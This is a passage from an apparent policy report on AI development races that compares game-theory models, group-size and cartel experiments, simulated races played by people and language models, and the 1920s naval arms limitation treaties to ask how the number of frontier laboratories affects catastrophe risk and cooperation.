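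The equilibrium depends on three numbers: how many developers there are, how much winning is worth compared with the loss from a catastrophe, and how much a small advantage improves the odds of winning. Polborn's formula gives the following risks if winning is worth a tenth of what a catastrophe costs and the danger grows steadily as restrictions loosen:

| Developers | Risk of catastrophe if a small advantage helps moderately | Risk of catastrophe if a small advantage is nearly decisive |
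|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

A developer that takes an extra risk bears the full danger of it, because a catastrophe is just as bad for that developer however many others also suffer. With more rivals, a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins. Adding rivals therefore reduces the benefit of recklessness to a developer, while the danger stays about the same.

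In the models of Armstrong and his co-authors, by contrast, a team that cuts corners adds to the danger only if it wins. Either assumption could hold for AI. Only the winner's choices matter if the main danger is that the first system to reach some threshold will be unsafe. But if any laboratory near the frontier could lose control of a system during training, each laboratory's haste is dangerous whether or not it wins, as Polborn assumes.

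Adding a competitor can still raise the risk in Polborn's model, because the most reckless developer alone determines how much restraint is possible. A newcomer that wants the prize more than the others do can make everyone less careful. If a third developer joined two others and valued winning at a fifth of the loss from a catastrophe instead of a tenth, the risk in the middle column would rise from 6.7% to 11%. These figures describe the safest equilibrium, but the model always has an equilibrium in which everyone abandons restraint completely. He proves his result about the number of developers only for cases where winning is worth no more than the loss from a catastrophe.

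### How long a laboratory will wait

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives dates and probabilities for the race. Its model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable, devotes 5% to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

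Moving more slowly gives safety research more time, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe before the period ends. But a laboratory that waits a month receives its payoff later and is less likely to win the commercial prize. Gan calculates the smallest reduction in danger that would persuade a laboratory to wait, and calls this the hurdle.

Let *N* be the number of laboratories and *r* the monthly discount rate. Let Π be the prize and *B* what each laboratory is worth without it. Let κ measure how much a month's head start improves a laboratory's odds of winning. Arriving a month sooner then raises a laboratory's expected payoff by a proportion

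*r* + κ(*N* − 1)Π/(*N*(Π + *NB*))

The first term is the benefit of being paid sooner, and the second is the benefit of better odds. But each laboratory counts only 1/*N* of the danger that its own speed adds. To persuade it to wait, the total reduction in danger must therefore be *N* times as large as this gain, which makes the hurdle

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)Π/(Π + *NB*)

Gan sets *r* at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and the prize at three times *B*. The hurdle is a reduction in cumulative hazard, the monthly danger added up over the takeoff period.

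| | Hurdle for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four laboratories racing | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A common rule is one limit that binds every laboratory at once. If every laboratory obeys it, the hurdle stays at *r* however many laboratories there are, because slowing them all equally doesn't change any laboratory's odds and the rule reflects all the danger. In a race without such a rule, the number of laboratories makes a large difference.

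Gan presents these figures as a scenario, not as estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability. The row for three laboratories is therefore an input to the model, and the other rows are results. If the three-way race has a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the chance under the common rule is 3.8%. If the chance in the three-way race is below about 12%, no value of κ makes three laboratories race at the assumed speed, because impatience and the danger they ignore would already make them go faster.

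The rising hurdle also depends on how Gan adds up the danger. In the table, each laboratory produces 1/*N* of the industry's danger, so a given laboratory becomes less dangerous whenever another one joins. If each laboratory's danger instead stays the same, a case Gan also considers, his formula gives a hurdle of 7.5% for two laboratories, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five, so five laboratories would each race no harder than two. As in Polborn's model, extra rivals need not make each laboratory more reckless once laboratories bear a fixed part of the danger they cause. In Gan's calculations, the total risk still rises as the number goes from one to five, because there are more dangerous projects.

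In Gan's model, newcomers also bring their own computing power. A new laboratory built on new data centres is closer to this case. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead divide a pool of fixed size, which is closer to what happens when a group of employees leaves a large laboratory with part of its funding and staff.

### One laboratory's restraint

If one of the three laboratories in Gan's model slows to the pace of the common rule on its own, the other two cut the share of computing power they devote to capability from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction if all three slowed to that pace. If one laboratory alone makes a smaller cut, to 10%, the probability falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do the same.

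UChicago Harris is more hopeful about such commitments, reporting that if one company can convince its rivals that it will slow down, they should slow down too. In Gan's model, whether they do depends partly on the number of laboratories, *N*. When one of several equal laboratories slows slightly, the others follow only if the prize, Π, is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times *B*. With two laboratories this threshold is zero, so the other one always slows. The prize must be worth more than three times *B* with three laboratories, eight times with four, and 15 times with five. If the prize is smaller, the others have a reason to speed up.

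One of the clearest advantages of small numbers in the race models is that a laboratory with one rival can expect a small act of restraint to bring some restraint in return. In a larger group, the same act may encourage the others to compete harder for the prize.

### Publishing everything

Gan finds that laboratories would slow to the pace of the common rule if each immediately published every capability finding. They would all work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead by working faster. Each laboratory's research would also bring forward everyone's progress and danger together, so it would weigh the full danger against the benefit of arriving sooner. This would hold for any number of laboratories.

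Publication would have to be complete and immediate. With Gan's value for κ, if laboratories published after five months, the head start would still multiply a laboratory's odds against each rival by about 1.5. Laboratories could also keep some findings private, which would give them a reason to race again. Foreign laboratories could read everything, an effect Gan leaves out.

Releasing a model's weights shares much less than this, because other laboratories don't learn everything about how the developer built the model, and the developer may already have a better model. Even so, the result complicates the case for closing open models to keep the number of frontier actors small, because secrecy also gives the remaining actors more to gain from winning the race.

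### When two firms pace themselves

In most of these models, each developer chooses once how careful to be and can't respond to what its rivals do. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, but more slowly than a racing firm advances. There is no risk as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

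The firms can pace themselves without a formal agreement. When they are level with each other and with safety knowledge, both advance only as fast as that knowledge does. If one gets ahead, the other races to catch up, which limits what the leader can gain.

Whether the firms race or pace themselves depends on how dangerous the technology is. When the danger is low they always race, and when it is high they always pace themselves. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster progress in safety and more patient firms both favour pacing.

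For example, suppose each firm's profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced, and safety knowledge advances half as fast as a racing firm does. Both firms then do better by pacing than by racing if going beyond the safe level brings a constant risk of disaster above 5% a year. But whether pacing lasts also depends on how much one firm could gain by going ahead alone.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is bleaker, concluding that the size of a catastrophe doesn't deter racing at all. In its model, the risk enters every player's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out when they decide when to deploy. A firm that holds back is no safer if a rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous system. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, the two firms can respond to each other, so one firm's restraint can lead to the other's and make both safer.

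This response depends on what firms can see. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that hide new capabilities for a fixed time before deploying them. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival can react, which makes pacing harder to sustain.

An earlier paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), studies firms that can stop developing AI but can't start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, in every equilibrium there is a limit that neither firm passes. If they find out only after a delay, each would rather stop second, because the first to stop falls behind while the other carries on and the danger continues. With a long enough delay, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium.

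The delay needed to make endless racing an equilibrium depends on how heavily firms discount the future. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 40% a year, its rival's progress lowers them at 20%, and the race carries a 50% yearly hazard of disaster. Solving the model with these invented numbers shows that endless racing is an equilibrium once the average delay exceeds three years and nine months if firms discount the future at 20% a year, or nine months if they discount it at 100%. Other equilibria, in which both firms stop, may still exist.

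### Why information can both help and harm

Armstrong and his co-authors find that information makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities do, but they are describing different kinds of information. In *Racing to the precipice*, teams learn how skilled they and their rivals are before making their only choice. A team that learns it is slightly behind knows that cutting safety could win the race, and nobody can respond afterwards. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm learns what its rival has done and can then respond. A firm that expects a quick response gains less by going ahead in secret.

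The best arrangement would therefore reveal breaches without revealing who is ahead. For example, inspectors could confirm that no laboratory had exceeded a training limit without publishing what each had achieved within it. This may be hard in practice, because an inspector who can tell whether a training run exceeds a limit can probably also estimate how capable the model will be, and rivals would learn who is ahead if that estimate leaked.

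*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* studies a promise by firms to share any extraordinary profits from AI. Before there is a clear leader, a well-designed promise can often make the race safer and raise every firm's expected payoff. Once firms know who is likely to win, the leader has more to lose by sharing. Short leads at the AI frontier may make such a promise easier to agree on, since few laboratories can be confident of still being ahead in six months.

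Telling laboratories that ignorance is safer also carries a risk. *AI race*, an entry in an online wiki on effective altruism, warns that this might make them more secretive and make it harder for them to trust one another. Laboratories that hide their skill usually conceal breaches too.

### Racing hard and keeping a deal

These models mostly predict how hard a given number of rivals would race without an agreement. How easily the same rivals could keep an agreement is a separate question, and the number of rivals can affect it differently.

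Gan's model makes the difference visible. Suppose the laboratories are all following the common rule, and one of them secretly gains a month on the others. Its expected payoff rises because it will be paid sooner and is more likely to win, and falls slightly because of the added danger. His formulas give the following net gain:

| Laboratories | Probability of catastrophe without a deal | Gain from a secret month's lead under a common rule |
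|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 75% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 81% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 81% | 2.5% |

In this model, the race becomes much more dangerous as the number of laboratories goes from two to four, so larger groups have more to gain from a common rule. Each laboratory's temptation to break the rule hardly changes. With more rivals, a laboratory that cheats can take the prize from more of them, but the prize is then a smaller part of what each laboratory expects to be worth.

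Whether the members keep the rule then depends on how soon the others would find out about a breach and how they would respond. Gan notes only that a secret advance would still improve a laboratory's odds, and he leaves detection and response to a companion paper on agreements between countries.

Fudenberg and Koh model a race between two firms and extend one result to any number of firms in a footnote. If every firm sees immediately when another stops, they will all stop by the same limit as two firms would. The last firm still racing would want to stop, so the one before it can stop safely, and so on back to the first. In this ideal case, the number of firms doesn't change the limit.

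They don't extend their analysis of delays to larger groups, where the number of firms would probably matter more. If each firm waits to see the one before it stop, and each wait lasts three months, the second firm stops three months after the first and the tenth stops 27 months after the first. But firms might all respond to the first stop instead, or share one inspector who informs everyone at once.

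None of these models therefore shows how easily more than two AI developers could keep an agreement when they detect breaches slowly, so the models do not support the claim that three laboratories would find a deal harder to keep than two. The cartel condition described earlier varies both the number of firms and the detection delay, but it leaves out the shared danger.

### Merging the Western projects into one

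Some people in AI policy have suggested combining the leading American laboratories, perhaps with those of allied countries, into a single project. Supporters mainly argue that the laboratories would stop racing one another, while opponents mainly argue that China would race harder because it would see a single, much stronger rival backed by the American government.

In Gan's model, a merger lowers the risk of catastrophe if nothing else changes. Suppose two American laboratories are competing with a Chinese one. If the American laboratories merge, the number of competitors falls from three to two, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that consolidation makes people better off in some circumstances.

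But a merger could change how much the remaining competitors care about winning. If both governments came to see the race as a contest for national power, a month's head start might seem much more important. In Gan's model, a rise in κ of about 70%, from 0.075 to 0.13, would make two competitors race as hard as the original three, cancelling the effect of the merger.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a merger could also raise the risk of disaster if it increased enmity. In the earlier table, five mild teams that know one another's skill have a 14% risk. If a merger left two teams with the same range of skill but full enmity, the risk would rise to 23%. In Polborn's model, merging down to two developers raises the risk even if attitudes stay the same, because the risk is highest with two. Going from three to two raises it only slightly, though, from 6.1% to 6.7% in the milder example.

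China's response to a merged project would depend partly on what it thought the project was for. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one side races, its opponents become more likely to race too, and it rejects the idea that each side does best by racing whatever the other does. If that is right, a merged project that set out to beat China would lose some of its safety benefit because China would speed up in response. A project that announced a verifiable limit on its own speed would provoke China less, but it would also have to convince its own government to accept the limit.

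A merger would also affect the chances of an agreement. As in any two-party deal, monitoring would be easier, but each side could hold out for better terms. Each government would directly control what it promised. A merged American project with a large lead might decide it did not need an agreement, or it might use the lead to slow down, as Askell and colleagues would expect.

A government can also change the race without merging competitors. UChicago Harris describes a publicly funded project that would put safety before speed and encourage private firms to be more cautious. This project would add a competitor, so the number of projects matters less in this model than their goals.

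A common rule for all the American laboratories would end the domestic race more directly. Unlike a merger, it would not pool their staff and computing power, so China would have less reason to fear a sudden advance. Its weakness, like that of one laboratory's restraint, is that Chinese laboratories could keep racing. But the American government could adopt the rule first and offer to tighten it if China did the same. A merger would be much harder to reverse if China responded badly.

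## Experiments on group size, cartels and simulated AI races

Race models assume that every laboratory works out its best move and makes it. People often don't, and many will cooperate for a while where a selfish player would free ride. Experimenters can measure how group size affects this cooperation by paying volunteers to play such a game with different numbers of players. When cooperation starts well, pairs usually keep it going longer than larger groups do. But when a contribution returns little to the person who makes it, larger groups can cooperate better.

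### What a contribution returns

In the standard public goods experiment, each player gets some tokens every round and divides them between a private account and a group account. A token in the private account earns points only for its owner, for example 1 point. A token in the group account earns a smaller amount for every member, including the contributor, for example 0.3 points each. The marginal return is the second amount divided by the first, which is 0.3 in this example. In the slowdown game, a laboratory gives up 6 and gets back 4 from its own restraint, so its marginal return is 0.67.

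The players face a prisoner's dilemma when the marginal return is below 1 but the return multiplied by the number of members is above 1. At a return of 0.3, a group needs at least four members before contributing benefits the group as a whole, while at 0.75 two are enough.

Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, tested groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013), in *Cooperation in small groups*, calculated the average contributions from the original data:

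| Group size | Share of tokens contributed, marginal return 0.3 | Share of tokens contributed, marginal return 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 43% |
| 10 | 26% | 44% |
| 40 | 44% | 39% |
| 100 | 40% | 38% |

At the low return, groups of 40 and 100 contributed more than the smaller groups. At the high return, the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance. The larger groups probably contributed more at the low return because a token does more good in a larger group. At a return of 0.3, a token produces a total of 1.2 points for a group of four and 30 for a group of 100, so a player who cares about the others has more reason to contribute in the larger group.

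### When the return shrinks as the group grows

Olson expected large groups to do worse partly because each member would get a smaller share of the benefit. The table leaves out this effect by holding the marginal return fixed. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, found that larger groups did worse when the marginal return fell with group size.

In their data, a token produces 3 points in total both in groups of four with a return of 0.75 and in groups of ten with a return of 0.3. The groups of four contributed 50% of their tokens and the groups of ten 29%. In the 1994 experiments, the corresponding shares were 43% and 26%.

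Either case could arise in AI. If a new laboratory enters with its own computing power, the return on the existing laboratories' restraint need not change. But suppose two laboratories each split into equal halves. Each half removes half as much danger by slowing down and has half as much to lose in a disaster, so its own benefit from restraint falls to a quarter. It also gives up half as much by slowing down, so its marginal return halves, for example from 0.75 to 0.375. Splitting should therefore hurt cooperation more than entry does, although both increase the number of laboratories.

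### Groups of two to eight

Experiments with groups of 40 or 100 provide little evidence about a frontier of two to ten firms. Nosenzo and colleagues tested smaller groups, with 364 students at the University of Nottingham. Each student played ten rounds in the same anonymous group, with 20 tokens a round. They couldn't talk, but after every round they saw what each member had contributed.

| Marginal return | Group size | Number of groups | Points a token produces for the group | Share contributed in the first round |
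|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 9 | 1.2 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 8 | 10 | 2.4 | 52% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 18 | 1.5 | 77% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 20 | 2.25 | 71% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 18 | 3 | 74% |
| 0.75 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 77% |

At the low return, groups of eight contributed 23% over the ten rounds and groups of four contributed 11%. Contributions in both group sizes fell almost to zero by the end.

At the high return, students were about as willing to start cooperating in a group of eight as in a pair. Contributions then stayed fairly steady in pairs until the last round, but fell in larger groups, and fell fastest in groups of eight. Over all ten rounds, pairs contributed the most and groups of eight the least.

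One explanation is that many people cooperate only as long as everyone else does, so a single persistent free rider can end a group's cooperation. Larger groups are more likely to contain one. A player in a pair can also see that free riding will provoke the other player.

These results count against the prediction from repeated games that larger groups can sustain cooperation more easily when a benefit is shared. They fit better with the opposing argument, that threats to stop cooperating are less credible in a larger group. The experiment isn't a clean test, though, because the students knew when the game would end.

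The slowdown game's return of 0.67 is close to the high return in this experiment, which suggests that two laboratories would keep a slowdown going longer than eight would. But nobody knows the true return. If a laboratory got back only a tenth of what it gave up, a slowdown would benefit its members only if at least 11 laboratories joined, so having few laboratories would hinder cooperation.

Other experimenters have fixed the total benefit of cooperating as well as the private cost. According to Nosenzo and colleagues, cooperation in those games was lower in larger groups, usually over a range of two to seven players, though in some studies the decline soon levelled off. Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez (2019) note in *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games* that scholars still disagree about whether larger groups cooperate more or less.

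### A member who would contribute alone

In all of these public goods experiments, the marginal return was below 1, so nobody gained by contributing alone. A group is privileged if at least one member has a return above 1. *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups* (Reuben and Riedl, 2009) compared privileged groups with ordinary ones, with and without a rule that let members pay to punish one another.

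Punishment was less effective at raising contributions in privileged groups. Members aimed it less at the worst free riders, and the free riders they punished increased their contributions by less. A laboratory that would slow down regardless of what the others did would guarantee some restraint, but its presence might make it harder to get the others to slow down too.

### Two sellers or four

Sellers who want to keep prices high face a similar problem, which experimenters have studied since the 1960s. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier experiments and ran new ones with two to five sellers. Each seller chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose.

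In an invented example, the price is 100 minus total output, and production costs nothing. Sellers who colluded perfectly would produce 50 units in total and charge 50. The table compares this with the equilibrium, where each seller produces the amount that maximises its own profit given what the others produce.

| Sellers | Equilibrium price | Increase in each seller's profit from full collusion | Increase in a seller's profit from one round of cheating | What Huck and colleagues found |
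|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33 | 13% | 13% | Some collusion |
| 3 | 25 | 33% | 33% | Output near equilibrium |
| 4 | 20 | 56% | 56% | No collusion |
| 5 | 17 | 80% | 80% | No collusion |

Larger groups have more to gain from colluding, but each seller also has more to gain from cheating. Markets with four or five sellers typically produced the equilibrium output or more.

Incentives in this kind of market change with the number of sellers, so it can't show whether the number itself matters. Some experiments in which sellers choose prices avoid this problem. Nosenzo and colleagues cite one from 1963 in which theory predicted the same price with two sellers as with three, yet pairs charged more. In another, from 2008, theory predicted *higher* prices with four sellers than with two, yet pairs still colluded more.

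More time helps pairs of sellers collude, but it may not help larger groups. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth had sellers play 1,200 rounds. Pairs slowly moved towards collusion, as pairs had in an earlier experiment. None of the markets with four sellers became permanently collusive, and their average output stayed above the equilibrium level.

### Communication and aimed punishment

Many of these sellers could not talk to one another. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reviews later work that found similar effects when sellers could not communicate. In one 2018 experiment, collusion increased when the number of sellers fell from six to four, and again when it fell from four to two.

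Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, compared markets in which sellers could exchange messages with markets in which they could not. Communication raised profits whatever the number of sellers, and most in medium-sized groups. Pairs may therefore have done better in the other experiments partly because they didn't need to talk. Governments can talk, and so can laboratories within the limits of competition law. A group of four or six laboratories might cooperate better than the experiments without communication suggest, especially if its main difficulty is agreeing on what to do.

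Targeted punishment can change the result even more. Roux and Thöni (2015) also found more collusion in pairs than in groups of four when sellers could respond to a cheat only by producing more, which hurts every seller. Letting sellers punish a particular rival made collusion easier and helped larger groups most. This supports Oye's argument about targeted retaliation. If governments could cut off a single violator's chips, the difference in how easily two parties and six cooperate might shrink or disappear.

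### People playing an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed 172 pairs of volunteers from Prolific, an online recruitment platform. Their results show how people respond to a single rival, but cannot show whether two rivals are safer than three or ten, because the experiment did not vary the number of players.

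Each player ran a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Safe development moved the company forward one step, and unsafe development moved it one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more in each round, whatever the rival did. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company that went furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

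The winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out its earnings. The chance of this was the fraction of rounds in which it had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair. These are the expected earnings in a race of nine rounds, the average length under the rules:

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player, if both always play safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
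| Each player, if both always play unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| A player that is unsafe once against a rival that is always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

When the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, two players who stay safe do much better than two who race. But a single unsafe move wins the whole prize if the rival never responds, and it carries little risk even when the maximum is 90%.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the prediction that players would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They based the game on a model in Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), *To regulate or not*. That model gives a reason to expect a difference, because in its short races with the same speed advantage, players learn to play safe only if the risk is above about 78%. But the volunteers behaved almost identically, choosing unsafe development 56% of the time at both levels. Their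 willingness to gamble in an earlier task didn't predict their choices either.

Fernández Domingos and Han later added the 10% treatment, in which players chose unsafe development 64% of the time. The difference was barely statistically significant. At 10%, two players who always race also earn slightly more than two who stay safe, so there is hardly a dilemma.

The other findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers hadn't planned in advance. The clearest is that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so. The odds were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. In the preregistered regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, the link narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

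The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. After a round in which both players played safe, the player who was behind was more likely to turn unsafe. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and it didn't hold after a player's own unsafe move. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that none of these associations establishes a cause.

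If players really do respond to a rival's last move, that tendency could help or harm a pair of laboratories. Each may match the other's restraint, as Gan's model predicts when one of two laboratories slows slightly, but each may also answer a single unsafe move with another. The experiment can't show whether adding rivals would weaken either response. It also doesn't treat safety as a public good, because a setback hurts only the winner and safe play by one company doesn't protect the other.

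### Language models playing an AI race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game and extended it to as many as five companies. They tested groups of three to five with two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, and ran ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk level.

| Companies | Payoff per round if all are safe | Payoff per round if all are unsafe | Unsafe choices by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices by GPT-5.4-nano |
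|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 22% | 84% |

Both models chose unsafe development most often with four companies, but neither model's rate rose or fell steadily with the number of rivals. In separate races between two companies, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development about 14% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano about 55%. GPT-5.4-nano was less safe with three companies, but the third company may not be the reason, because Pham and colleagues did not match the two-company races to the larger ones.

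The payoff columns, which follow from the game's rules, show that the payoffs also change with the number of companies. The companies share a fixed benefit each round, but each still loses the full number of points for behaving safely. If five companies all behave safely, each has a net loss every round. A change in behaviour could therefore come from the payoffs rather than the number of players, as in the public goods experiments with a falling marginal return. The prompts also get longer as companies join.

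It is also unclear whether these models understood the race they were playing. Pham and colleagues tested a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time, and how a round would change that state only 22% of the time. This does not show how well the OpenAI models understood the race, but it shows that a model can produce plausible moves while losing track of who is ahead.

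Small changes in the instructions also had large effects. Telling a model that its company's executive was inclined to take risks, rather than being very cautious, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. By comparison, the largest difference between group sizes was 11 points. Simulations like these can help researchers find flaws in an experiment's design before paying human volunteers, but they offer almost no evidence about how the number of firms affects a real race.

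### From students to states and firms

Experiments have one advantage over history because the experimenter decides how many players there are. In a real industry, the number of firms may depend on whether they cooperate. For example, a cartel that keeps prices high can attract new sellers, and a price war can drive some out. But when students in randomly formed pairs cooperate for longer than students in randomly formed groups of eight, group size is very likely the cause.

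The Nottingham students also learned about every contribution at the end of each round, so slow detection can't explain why their larger groups did worse. AI labs and governments would have to keep an agreement with much less information. If hidden breaches are harder to trace in a larger group, the experiments may understate the advantage of having few parties.

The student experiments could equally overstate how much harder cooperation is in larger groups. The students had no treaty, no inspectors and no way to fine anyone, and institutions like these exist partly to help larger groups cooperate. The students also had equal power, whereas a large AI agreement could rely on one or two powerful members to enforce it.

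Students in the Nottingham experiment had nothing to negotiate. Each chose a contribution without needing the others' consent, so nobody could hold out for better terms. The experiment therefore tests how well groups keep cooperation going, where theory already gives small groups an advantage. It leaves out bargaining, where two essential parties may do worse than ten.

The payments were also small. The Nottingham students earned about £12 each on average, and the bonus in the AI race was at most £5. A player might cooperate out of politeness when a mistake costs a few pence, but not when it could ruin a company or lose a war. Higher stakes could also make people more careful, particularly if they share the danger. None of these experiments included a disaster that would hurt every player, so they don't test Polborn's prediction that two rivals could be the most dangerous number.

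Firms and governments also decide differently from students. They employ analysts and lawyers, answer to investors or voters, and may change leaders halfway through an agreement. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* (2014) is one of the few studies to compare students and managers directly. When sellers couldn't communicate, pairs colluded more often than groups of three, but among the managers the difference was not statistically significant. This is a reason not to assume that AI lab executives would respond to a third rival as students do, though it doesn't prove that group size matters less to managers.

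## Historical cases: naval treaties, chemical producers and price cartels

Governments and companies have made agreements with much higher stakes than experiments with student volunteers. Between 1922 and 1936, five naval powers limited their battleships, failed to limit their cruisers, partly succeeded at a second attempt, and then let the limits lapse. A handful of chemical companies resisted restrictions on ozone-depleting gases for twelve years and then supported them. In both cases the outcome changed while the number of actors stayed small, so something other than the small number must explain the change. Price cartels provide a different kind of evidence because economists have studied hundreds of them, ranging from two members to several hundred.

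### Five navies in Washington

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning battleships that they could hardly afford. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that nobody start a new capital ship (a battleship or battlecruiser) for ten years. The three powers would also scrap the ones they were building and keep their total tonnage in the ratio 10:10:6. 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war, calls this offer an "anchor" for the rest of the talks. The treaty of February 1922 kept Hughes's ratio and added France and Italy:

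| | Capital ships kept at first | Limit on capital ships (tons) | Limit on aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

With so few navies, the negotiators could bargain over individual ships. The treaty text, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), lists all 70 ships by name. Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes wanted scrapped. According to the blog Naval Gazing (2018), the three largest powers agreed to scrap more old ships so that Japan could keep the *Mutsu*, the United States could complete two similar battleships, and Britain, which had none under construction, could build two. The concession to Japan led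 to two others, which is manageable among three delegations but would be much harder among ten.

Japan also had leverage because no limit would work without it. The Japanese and American navies each saw the other as their most likely enemy, and Japanese admirals wanted 70% of American tonnage, not 60%. Tokyo accepted 60% once the United States and Britain agreed not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. Japan accepted the same rule for several of its outlying islands, but not for its home islands. A smaller fleet close to its own bases could hold off a larger one far from home, so these restrictions made up for much of the missing tonnage. An American critic, in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), dismissed the quarrel over the ratio as a "cloud of dust" that hid Japan's real objective. Hughes knew that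 Japan would settle for 60%, because American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegates.

France refused a low limit on submarines, and Britain then refused to limit the smaller warships it would need to hunt them. The treaty therefore restricted each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no limit on how many a navy could have, so the naval race moved to cruisers.

The five powers had no inspectors. Each had to tell the others when it started a replacement ship, how large it would be and when it was finished. The treaty allowed three years to build one, so even if rivals took a year to discover an illegal battleship, they would have two more to respond. A ship's weight was harder to check than its existence, and both Japan and Italy later built cruisers well over the 10,000-ton limit.

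### The same three navies fail, then agree

In 1927 President Calvin Coolidge invited the other four powers to Geneva to negotiate limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy declined, which left three parties. The talks lasted six weeks and ended without an agreement.

Britain and the United States had both accepted parity in principle but disagreed about what it meant. Britain said it needed about 70 cruisers, most of them small, to protect trade routes around the world. The United States had few overseas bases, so it wanted larger cruisers that could cross the Pacific and carry 8-inch guns, within a lower total tonnage. The limit Washington wanted would have left Britain with too few ships, while the higher limit London wanted would have forced the United States to build far more than it wanted or accept a weaker fleet. Having fewer countries at the conference did not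 remove this main obstacle, because the dispute was between two countries whose agreement was essential.

In London in 1930, the same three powers reached an agreement by dividing cruisers into two classes:

| | Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches (tons) | Other cruisers (tons) | All cruisers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 180,000 | 143,500 | 323,500 |
| British Empire | 146,800 | 192,200 | 339,000 |
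| Japan | 108,400 | 100,450 | 208,850 |

The United States got more heavy cruisers, Britain got more light ones, and their totals came within 5% of each other. Japan was again allowed 60% as much tonnage as the United States in heavy cruisers, the class it cared about most. But the United States agreed to delay its last three heavy cruisers, so Japan would have about 70% for most of the treaty's term.

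This is the cleanest comparison in the naval record because the same parties negotiated in both years. By 1930 Britain and the United States had new leaders, who had settled much of their dispute before the conference began, and the economic slump had given every government more reason to save money. The negotiators had also found a better way to define parity.

France and Italy attended the London conference but stayed out of the cruiser limits, because Italy demanded parity with France and France refused. All five powers did agree to extend the halt in battleship building through 1936, according to the treaty text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. Britain worried about what the French and Italian navies might build, so the three powers that accepted cruiser limits added a clause letting any of them exceed its limits if new ships built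 by a country outside those limits threatened its security.

### How the limits ended

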